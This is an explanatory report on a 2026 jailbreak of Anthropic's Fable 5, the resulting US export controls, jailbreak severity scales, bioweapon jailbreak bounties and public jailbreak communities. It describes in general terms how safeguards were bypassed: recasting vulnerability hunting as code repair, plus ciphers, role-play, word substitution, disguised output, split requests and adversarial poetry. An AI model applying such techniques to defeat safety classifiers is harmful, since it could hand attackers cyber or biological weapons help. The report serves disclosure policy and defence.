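Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstruct how the report reached the government. Amazon first told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that other companies' models also worried him. This account of the calls comes from two people familiar with Amazon, one of Anthropic's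 largest investors. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The directive barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval. US export rules count giving a technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the restriction covered even some Anthropic employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

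| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 becomes available again |

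Reports differ on how long the episode lasted because they count different things. The dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) show that the controls lasted 18 days and the public was without Fable 5 for 19 days. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* gives a round figure of "three weeks".

### What is established and what is alleged

The directive's existence is well established. Anthropic described it on the day, Bloomberg obtained a copy, and a US official confirmed it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic has also confirmed that the government acted after learning of the Amazon report. Most accounts of the conversations in between come from one side or the other, often anonymously.

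According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat.

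These accounts conflict more over how much warning Anthropic received than over whether it refused. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor and kept the model online until the directive arrived, which Sacks could fairly describe as a refusal. But if Anthropic had only 90 minutes to fix the model or withdraw it, withdrawal was the only practical way to comply, because training and testing a new safeguard classifier takes far longer.

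The government may also have had other reasons. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the decision to suspicions that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was released. Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to about 50 organisations that were not on the administration's approved list, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. If these reports are right, the jailbreak may have settled an argument already under way. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, but according to Tom's Hardware, Sacks denied that this had anything to do with the controls.

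### How serious the jailbreak was

The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic showed her the Amazon paper privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

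*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, so an attacker could use a repair request to look for weaknesses. A script that tests a repair can also show how to trigger the flaw on an unrepaired machine. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only that the model had identified a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities. Its June 30 post added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

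Anthropic mainly argued that attackers could already get the same help from other models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could produce the same exploit demonstration. These tests are strong evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers little they did not already have. This evidence holds whether or not the vulnerabilities were already known, which matters because some of the code was new.

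Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had refused the original request only out of caution. The company had set the classifier to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It calls this extra blocking a "safety margin" and says the Amazon jailbreak fell within it, meaning that the model did something the classifier usually blocks, but not the kind of work the classifier is meant to prevent. An outside tester could not easily tell the difference, because a refusal looks the same in both cases. Anthropic did not publish its detailed list of what the classifier should and should not block until July.

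Officials could accept all of Anthropic's tests and still worry that a simple change of wording could release the abilities that set Mythos apart. One told Axios that they did not consider other models a threat to national security because none reached the level of Mythos. Amazon's test could not show whether the technique released those abilities, because weaker models could also find the vulnerabilities in the code it used. Finding out would require repeating the test on code whose flaws only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its posts do not describe such a test.

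Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by moving to fix the problem or pausing access. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had told Anthropic that the release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

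Moussouris sided with Anthropic and went further, writing that the behaviour was "not a guardrail bypass" because software defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair. In her view, removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. She had also helped renegotiate earlier international export controls on "intrusion software", adopted in 2013, which were worded so broadly that they accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure.

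About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 is more effective at this than any other model. The signatories had stronger support for their claim that other models could do what Amazon had shown.

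The expert opinion was less independent than readers might assume from the number of signatures. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, and Anthropic had chosen her. Her colleagues had to rely on descriptions of it. Axios later quoted a source who said the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", so her review did little to persuade the people who had imposed the controls. An established coordinator such as CERT/CC, or a panel both sides had agreed on beforehand, might have had more influence.

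Some of the government's demands may have been impossible to meet. Press accounts said officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, and The Decoder responded that no developer knows how to build them. Anthropic had said the same when it released Fable 5. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But the company had helped create the alarm. The Decoder recalled that Amodei said in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death" if it released dangerous scientific knowledge.

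The dispute also exposed a gap in the usual disclosure procedure. Amazon followed the first step by telling Anthropic, but the government learned of the jailbreak within two days of the model's release and acted before the two companies had agreed on how serious the report was. Intel had the opposite problem in 2018, when it drew complaints for leaving the US government out of the Spectre embargo.

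### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that what occasionally gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic announced the classifier on June 30, 18 days after the directive, but does not say when it was ready. This is one of the few dated examples of how quickly a developer can respond to a jailbreak. It may not be typical, because Anthropic's most valuable product was offline and the company was working closely with the government.

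Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine programming and debugging, a drawback Moussouris had predicted. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Opus 4.8 could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's test, so the change hinders attackers very little on code of that difficulty. It would matter more for harder code, where Opus 4.8 might miss flaws that Fable 5 could find.

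Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong". *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) announced FAR.AI's leaderboard on July 29. The leaderboard's zero for Fable 5 independently supports that assessment, since it probably applies to the strengthened version. The zero covers only universal jailbreaks, so it does not contradict Amazon's much narrower finding.

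Anthropic also promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks. A finder who reports a serious jailbreak to the company should therefore expect the government to hear about it during the embargo.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners during the suspension. In July it published a fuller version as an early draft and asked for criticism. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

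The person rating a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is how many kinds of target, task or attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
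- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A published jailbreak gets the full score, and so does one that is very easy to find.

The rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, except that a capability gain of zero ends the process at CJS-0. Raters can use their judgement to raise the calculated level, but not to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output is dangerous enough by itself, no mitigation will be available soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unfixed one.

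The floor prevents a developer from calculating a high score and then explaining it away, but the developer can still choose low scores to begin with. Capability gain leaves the most room for this because the rater must decide which existing tools to compare the model with and whether an expert would find the output useful.

A jailbreak can score 0 on discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted finder keeps it confidential. Its severity can therefore be lower if the finder reports it privately than if they publish it. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, since fewer people can use a secret technique. But a developer that handles reports in order of severity might leave a confidential one until later, and the finder could get a faster response by threatening to publish. The score for secrecy is also a guess, because nobody knows whether someone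 else has found the same technique.

### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical case in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell. This vulnerability in a widely used logging library became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Suppose first that this happens in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The jailbreak gives an attacker something valuable and new, so it scores high for capability gain. If the technique worked only on this vulnerability, it would score 0 for breadth, which would limit the total. The rater could still raise the final level, because Anthropic counts a previously unknown critical vulnerability in widely deployed software as a reason to do so.

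Suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and the model finds the same vulnerability. Every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0. The rater stops there, even if the jailbreak is public and works on the first try. The model produces the same output in both cases, but attackers' other tools have improved.

By this reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would probably also be CJS-0 if the rater accepted Anthropic's tests of other models. The official who was worried about Mythos might object that the scale measures the output in the report, while the danger is what else the technique could unlock. The breadth axis is supposed to cover this, but a capability gain of zero ends the scoring before the rater considers breadth. A finder who suspects that a jailbreak could unlock more than the reported output would therefore need to test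 it on at least one task that other available models can't do.

### The Forum's version and the software score

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It released Version 1.0 of its own scale in November 2026 and is taking comments until December 21, according to Kumari in *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the scoring and says the Forum advises against relying on it yet.

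The Forum uses nearly the same four factors and scores each from 0 to 3. It groups the first two as severity and the other two as likelihood, then combines the groups into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain again matters most, and Tom's Hardware describes it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it lets the model perform cyberattacks about as well as it could without safeguards. Anthropic's top score depends on whether the output would help an expert do serious damage, so the two scales could rate the same jailbreak differently.

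Both scales resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard formula behind the two scores that EchoLeak received, but they differ from it mainly in how they treat time. A CVSS base score depends on how an attacker reaches a flaw, what the attacker needs and how much damage follows. Log4Shell has a base score of 10 out of 10, which did not fall when scanners became able to detect the flaw. CVSS users can adjust a score for whether working attack code exists, but not for whether attackers have other ways to achieve the same result.

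| | CVSS | Anthropic's draft | Forum's Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Software vulnerabilities | Cyber jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks |
| Result | 0 to 10 | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |
| If attackers have equally good tools | Base score unchanged | CJS-0 | Capability gain of 0 |
| Log4Shell now | 10 for the vulnerability | CJS-0 for a jailbreak that finds it | Gain of 0, by the same reasoning |

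A moving baseline suits jailbreaks better than a fixed one, because a model's help is dangerous only if attackers can't easily get it elsewhere. With a moving baseline, a rating is meaningless without a date, and developers have to repeat their comparisons as other models improve. Tom's Hardware notes that a zero is unlikely to mean the same in 2028 as in 2026.

Tom's Hardware counts language models with weaker safeguards among an attacker's alternatives, so one developer's carelessness can lower the severity of jailbreaks in everyone else's models. This may accurately describe the risk from each jailbreak. But if several companies' models give the same dangerous help, each company could rate its own jailbreak as adding nothing, and none would have much reason to act first. The Forum addresses part of this problem by saying that a score of zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that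 developers should handle it through their normal policies.

Techzine objects that Anthropic is "bidding to author a rulebook" for the whole industry. Anthropic involved its competitors and asked for outside comments, and the Forum's version belongs to more than one company. However, Tom's Hardware found Anthropic's and the Forum's documents "strikingly similar", and all of the Forum's founders would use the scale to rate failures of their own products.

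Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues for a standard anyway. If developers can never eliminate jailbreaks, they need a common way to decide which ones to deal with first, a lesson the software industry took two decades to learn about vulnerabilities. With a common scale, when a developer disputes the severity of one of FAR.AI's findings, FAR.AI could also ask which axis is in question and test that point. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also complain that developers set their own timetables for updating safeguards and do not guarantee action, and neither scale lets outsiders enforce a deadline.

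A scale probably would not have prevented the suspension in June. It could have given Anthropic and the government a shared vocabulary, but they would still have had to agree on the capability gain, which they disputed. Anthropic has also not proposed a level at which a government should step in.

### An open channel for cyber jailbreaks

On June 30, Anthropic announced a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It runs on HackerOne, a platform many companies use to receive vulnerability reports.

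Because the programme requires no confidentiality agreement, a finder can agree on a publication date with Anthropic and still tell other vendors about the jailbreak before then. This matters for techniques that work on more than one model. If a jailbreak also worked on GPT-5.5, the finder could warn OpenAI at once, so both companies could prepare mitigations before publication. The finder would have to contact each company separately because the programme accepts reports only about Anthropic's model.

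Anthropic said it would create a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks. It announced no comparable commitment for less severe reports. The company also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which gives finders a reason to report before the relevant records are deleted.

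The programme does not accept everything that people call a jailbreak. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so it does not treat a prompt that reveals them as a security problem. It also distinguishes between getting past the model's own refusals and getting past the separate classifiers. When Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny's post showed only a way past the model's refusals.

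## Biological-weapons bounties: details that are never published

Anthropic offers outside researchers up to $35,000, and OpenAI offers $50,000, for a universal jailbreak (one that works on many different requests) that gets their models to help with biological weapons. Both companies require participants to sign a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already blocked. Some of this material should probably stay secret permanently, especially the models' answers. But the agreements also cover facts that would help an attacker very little, such as whether anyone has succeeded.

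### What the companies pay for

Anyone can apply to join Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), but the company chooses who takes part. Under the March 16 terms, participants get free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the current safeguard classifiers, along with a set of harmful questions about biology. Anthropic pays for new techniques that work across the questions and produce detailed answers. It sets the amount at its sole discretion, using an unpublished grading scale.

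Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's permission to reveal any jailbreak, the questions, details of the classifiers or the names of other participants. Anthropic may publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and without owing them anything further. The danger of the material can't fully explain why the rules differ, since a dangerous prompt is equally dangerous whoever publishes it.

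OpenAI's bounty is for a single prompt that, in a new chat, gets the model to answer all of OpenAI's questions without triggering moderation. The company ran separate rounds for ChatGPT agent (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025) and GPT-5 (*GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025). Applicants had to submit a short track record and a 150-word plan. A third round (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026) covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Under the terms of all three rounds, "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). In July 2026, OpenAI made the bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026).

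| Round | Target | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ten, on weapons of several kinds | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 (open to the public) | Later classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Eight, on chemical weapons | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Number not announced | $25,000 |
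| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, terms of March 2026 | Its most advanced model | A confidential set, on biology | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Five, on biology | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| OpenAI, from July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | A confidential set, on biology | $50,000 |

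OpenAI pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for the most serious flaws in its software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). But the base reward for most critical flaws in ChatGPT is at most $30,000, so $50,000 for a jailbreak is not low by the company's standards. Someone who gets answers to only some of the biology questions may receive a smaller award or nothing.

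### What the companies have published about the results

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results of the first two challenges in the table. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one jailbreak that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. The company paid the four $55,000 in total. It published their names and the general kinds of technique that had worked, including ciphers, role-play and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones.

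The demo was easier to break than a real product for two reasons. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live product it could have updated them when it noticed an attack.

For a newer system, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, which produced one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), specifies that no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. An attack that got full answers to some of the questions, or less detailed answers to all of them, would therefore not have counted as universal.

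Readers can use the published testing hours to judge that result. The 2025 demo produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At the same rate, testers of the new system would still have a 63 percent chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the new system is stronger, especially since the testers and conditions also differed. Anthropic has better evidence from a separate comparison, in which a classifier that read questions and answers together cut successful attacks by more than half.

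OpenAI's announcements of its later rounds leave out how many people entered the earlier ones, how long they spent and whether anyone won. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 because the first amount attracted too few good testers or because it simply wanted more of them.

### The case for permanent secrecy

Publishing a software flaw helps users protect themselves, but users of a hosted AI model have no patch to install, so publishing a working jailbreak prompt does little to help them. The prompt is useful to other developers and to researchers, but they can receive it privately.

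The harmful output also stays harmful after the developer has blocked the jailbreak, because accurate instructions for building a weapon work regardless of which model wrote them or whether it would write them again. Such instructions are an information hazard, meaning true information whose publication would help people do harm. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* cites a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in 2025, and that experts considered some of the information in the conversations they examined dangerously accurate.

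A technique can keep working after the original prompt stops working. Some participants in the February 2025 demo succeeded by replacing suspicious words. When Anthropic tested that generation of classifiers further, it found them still vulnerable to attacks that disguised the model's output in a similar way, and also to attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces.

Some of these attacks made the model much less capable, reducing its score on a test of advanced science from 74 percent to as low as 32 percent. Anthropic worried that attackers could develop versions that preserved more of the model's ability, and a published prompt would give them a starting point. Old jailbreaks are also useful to defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company retested the model against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods.

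The case for never publishing a prompt is stronger when the model's weights have been released, because a prompt that works on a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 will keep working there whatever Moonshot does to its own service. However, someone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so the prompt adds less to what they can already do.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media is unsafe, and their proposed agreements would still keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret. But they object to keeping everything else secret indefinitely.

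### The case against it

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the current agreements protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. A company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to understate the seriousness of a successful jailbreak. Anthropic grades submissions privately, and a participant who disagrees with a grade can't show the jailbreak to an independent biologist without permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and to let participants appeal to an independent expert.

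The argument about reputation is plausible, but the companies' motives are hard to establish from their terms. Anthropic named the people who beat its 2025 demo and has since described weaknesses in the demo's classifiers. An appendix to a report on its safeguards also describes an uplift trial, an experiment to measure how much a model helps people, that used a recently discovered jailbreak. In each case, though, Anthropic chose what to disclose, and a participant who thought it had left out something important would have needed its consent to say so.

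Outsiders also can't check whether the remedy works throughout a company's systems. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, August 2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report. Bounty participants probably wouldn't have noticed the gap, because they test a copy of the model that Anthropic sets up for them, so letting them publish wouldn't have revealed it. Finding it would have required an inspector with access to the company's internal systems.

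Other developers may not hear about a jailbreak that also works on their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether the bounty agreements let a participant warn a second company. The company running the bounty could pass on the warning, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to an information-sharing agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to reveal how much they use that agreement. A developer outside the Forum may also get no warning.

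Katie Moussouris, who also built Microsoft's first bug bounty, objects to the agreements themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote her asking why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them" when payment isn't guaranteed. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, made similar complaints about the GPT-5.5 bounty. One said the work was in their field but signing was "a lot to ask". If many skilled people feel the same way, the companies are testing their safeguards against a less skilled group of testers than they could have had.

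Neither company answers Moussouris's objection on its programme pages. Anthropic says only that the agreement protects the programme's confidentiality. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic says it restricts entry so that it can respond to submissions promptly. That could justify limiting the number of participants, but it doesn't explain why they must stay silent about a jailbreak the company has blocked. Anthropic can run a reporting programme without such an agreement, as it does with its open channel for cyber jailbreaks, though it doesn't pay for those reports.

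Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate one point when they write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere to disclose a weapons jailbreak safely. The policy for Anthropic's ordinary security bounty excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. Since May 2025 the company has also accepted reports from people who find universal jailbreaks for biological threats on public websites. These routes are better than nothing, but the policy's instructions for emailing include no commitment to reply or to fix the problem by a given date.

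### Four things a company can keep secret

The two sides disagree less once they consider the output, the prompt, the technique and the existence of the flaw separately.

The harmful output should stay secret permanently. A biologist may need to read it to judge how serious the jailbreak is, but nobody else needs to. A finder can often produce only as much of it as the vendor needs, for example by testing most variations of a jailbreak on harmless questions that the classifier also blocks.

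The exact prompt could in principle become safe to publish once every affected model has a defence that also stops close variations, but this is hard to establish, especially if people can download one of the models. Publishing the prompt would also have little benefit, because researchers studying the attack can ask for it privately. To show how the attack works, a finder could publish a version that asks for something harmless.

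The technique is the most difficult of the four because it is useful both to attackers and to people building defences. A developer that has never heard of a method can't test for it. Anthropic publicly described its two classes of attack when it announced a system designed to resist them. That seems a sensible point to end the secrecy, if other vendors have had time to prepare. But a participant in its bounty who discovered one of those classes would have needed permission to publish the same description.

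Companies and researchers have said publicly that these safeguards can fail. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that all models then in use were "jailbreakable to some extent". In July 2026, Constantin reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco's researchers had got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88 percent. Cisco's result doesn't contradict Anthropic's report of no universal jailbreak, because getting some dangerous information is easier than getting detailed answers to a whole set of questions.

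However, attackers may not know which model is currently vulnerable, and an announcement could lead them to it. That is a reason to keep a particular flaw secret until the vendor has a mitigation or a deadline has passed, but a poor reason to keep it secret for years, because customers and governments need to know how often safeguards fail and how quickly each company responds.

### What readers can check when a study withholds its prompts

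For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (November 2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent them to 25 models, which complied 62 percent of the time on average. They also had a language model turn 1,200 requests from an existing safety benchmark into verse, which raised the success rate from about 8 percent in prose to 43 percent. They withheld the harmful poems and printed a harmless one about baking to show the style.

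Readers could still check the main claim without the original poems, because the claim is about verse in general. They could put requests from a benchmark into verse, send both versions to the same models and see whether the verse succeeded more often.

The 62 percent figure is much harder to check because it depends on 20 particular poems. If a second team wrote its own poems and succeeded 30 percent of the time, it couldn't tell whether its poems were worse or the vendors had improved their safeguards. Readers also can't judge how harmful the answers were. Three language models graded them, and people checked only a sample. Nguyen and colleagues found with other jailbreaks that changing the grader can greatly alter the success rate.

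Withholding the poems probably gave limited protection, since the title reveals the technique and attackers who can't write verse can have a language model do it. Still, the study shows that researchers can publish a technique and its success rates without giving readers a working prompt. If a technique is easy to apply once named, a more cautious team would also delay naming it.

### A graded release

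A graded release gives each group only the information it can use. Suppose a finder has a technique that gets detailed answers to all eight questions in a biological test. It works on one company's model in 30 of 40 tries. The finder has not signed a bounty agreement and has set a 60-day deadline.

| Day | Recipient | What they receive | What the finder withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vendor | Prompts, method, settings, all 40 results and the answers, through an encrypted channel | A few new variations, for testing the remedy later |
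| 3 | Other vendors that may be affected, and government evaluators | The method and a harmless demonstration | The harmful answers |
| 60 at the latest | The public | The general class of attack, the models affected, success rates and dates | Prompts, answers and the details of the method |

On day 3 the finder writes to two other developers and to the British and American government evaluators, AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The developers don't need the first company's answers because they can test the method on their own questions. One developer finds that the method works on its model in 12 of 40 tries, and the other can't reproduce it.

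The first vendor deploys a new classifier on day 20. The finder gives the unused variations to AISI, which gets no harmful answers in 300 attempts, so the success rate for those variations is probably below about 1 percent. The public would have more reason to trust this result than the vendor's own announcement, but an attacker might still find a variation that AISI didn't try.

The public notice might then state that a technique for disguising text defeated the biological safeguards of two companies' models. It would give the technique's success rates before and after the first company's fix and name AISI as the tester. A hospital or a legislator could use the notice to compare how the companies responded. An attacker would learn that disguising text sometimes works, which Anthropic has already published.

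If the second company had done nothing by day 60, the finder would have to decide whether to name its model. Naming it would put pressure on the company but also tell attackers which model was still vulnerable. The finder could first ask the government evaluators to press for a repair, and publish the notice on time, naming only the repaired model. If that also failed, the finder could name the second model without describing the class of attack. The deadline would still put pressure on the company, since a notice that its safeguards had failed would embarrass it even if the notice gave no usable method.

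A participant in either company's bounty would need permission for everything after day 0. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed changes would remove most of that obstacle by letting participants tell governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. Transluce's 2026 policy also has an exception for information hazards. The finder, vendors and evaluators could set a date to review whether the method still needs protection, so that it does not stay secret by default.

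## Pliny the Liberator: full disclosure in public jailbreak communities

On June 10, 2026, one day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, an anonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had broken its safeguards. Anthropic said he had not, and no outside tester appears to have confirmed either account. Pliny is known for publishing jailbreaks within hours or days of a model's release, but on July 24 he posted that he had a universal jailbreak and would withhold it for a disclosure period because he feared further bans on models.

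### How the communities work

Jailbreakers share their methods through public posts, collections of prompts and chat servers. Pliny told VentureBeat (2024) that his Discord server began with a few Twitter friends who challenged each other to extract custom chatbots' hidden instructions. By December 2025 it had 40,000 members, according to the podcast notes in Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*. Six months later, Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026) put membership at more than 20,000, which may be an older count. Pliny also helps lead BT6, a group of 28 hackers who vet new members for skill and integrity.

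People who find software flaws can cite a vendor's advisory as proof of their work, but jailbreakers earn much of their credit by being the first to break a new model. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 13, 2024, and Pliny posted a working jailbreak prompt at 2:29 that afternoon. In August 2025, he announced that he had broken GPT-OSS, a pair of OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download, about a day after their release. Dataconomy (2025) reported that OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 challenge to find new risks in the models, but that Pliny posted his results publicly instead of submitting them privately.

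This kind of reputation can lead to paid work. In 2024 Pliny was doing contract jobs that included red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Infobae reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has since given him money and that Pliny has helped OpenAI strengthen its safeguards. The companies he embarrasses are also potential customers. But the race to be first leaves little time to retest a prompt or check whether a dangerous-looking answer is correct.

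### Why Pliny publishes

Pliny has given several reasons for jailbreaking models, and only some of them resemble the reasons software researchers gave for full disclosure. He told VentureBeat that he intensely dislikes being told he can't do something, and that each new jailbreak feels like a victory over a company's resources and staff. He wants people to know what current models can really do. He also thinks removing restrictions would make models more useful for tasks such as medical and financial analysis, and would reduce the risk of a future conflict between humans and sentient AI.

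Infobae, citing an article in Time, reports that Pliny began sharing his techniques publicly after several companies ignored his private warnings. If that is why he published, he had the same complaint as many of the researchers who posted software flaws to Bugtraq in the 1990s. But in 2024 he told VentureBeat that AI developers had contacted him and were "quite impressed".

Pliny's view of safeguards is harder to reconcile with wanting flaws fixed. In the 2024 interview he called guardrails and content filters "relatively fruitless endeavors", but he also defended responsible red teaming as the best way to find harmful vulnerabilities and patch them. The Latent Space notes are more critical, describing guardrails as "security theater" that makes models less capable without making anyone safer. In this view, openly available models will soon match closed ones, so safety work should focus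 on the systems around a model and on the physical world. Someone with this view could still want a company to fix a flaw, but might be just as satisfied if the company abandoned the safeguard.

He also objects to the terms on which companies buy jailbreaks. According to the podcast notes, he did not pursue the reward in Anthropic's public test of its classifiers because of bugs in the interface, errors by the automatic judge, changes to the goal and Anthropic's refusal to release the data. BT6 has also turned down commercial work because its members want the data from their tests to be open source.

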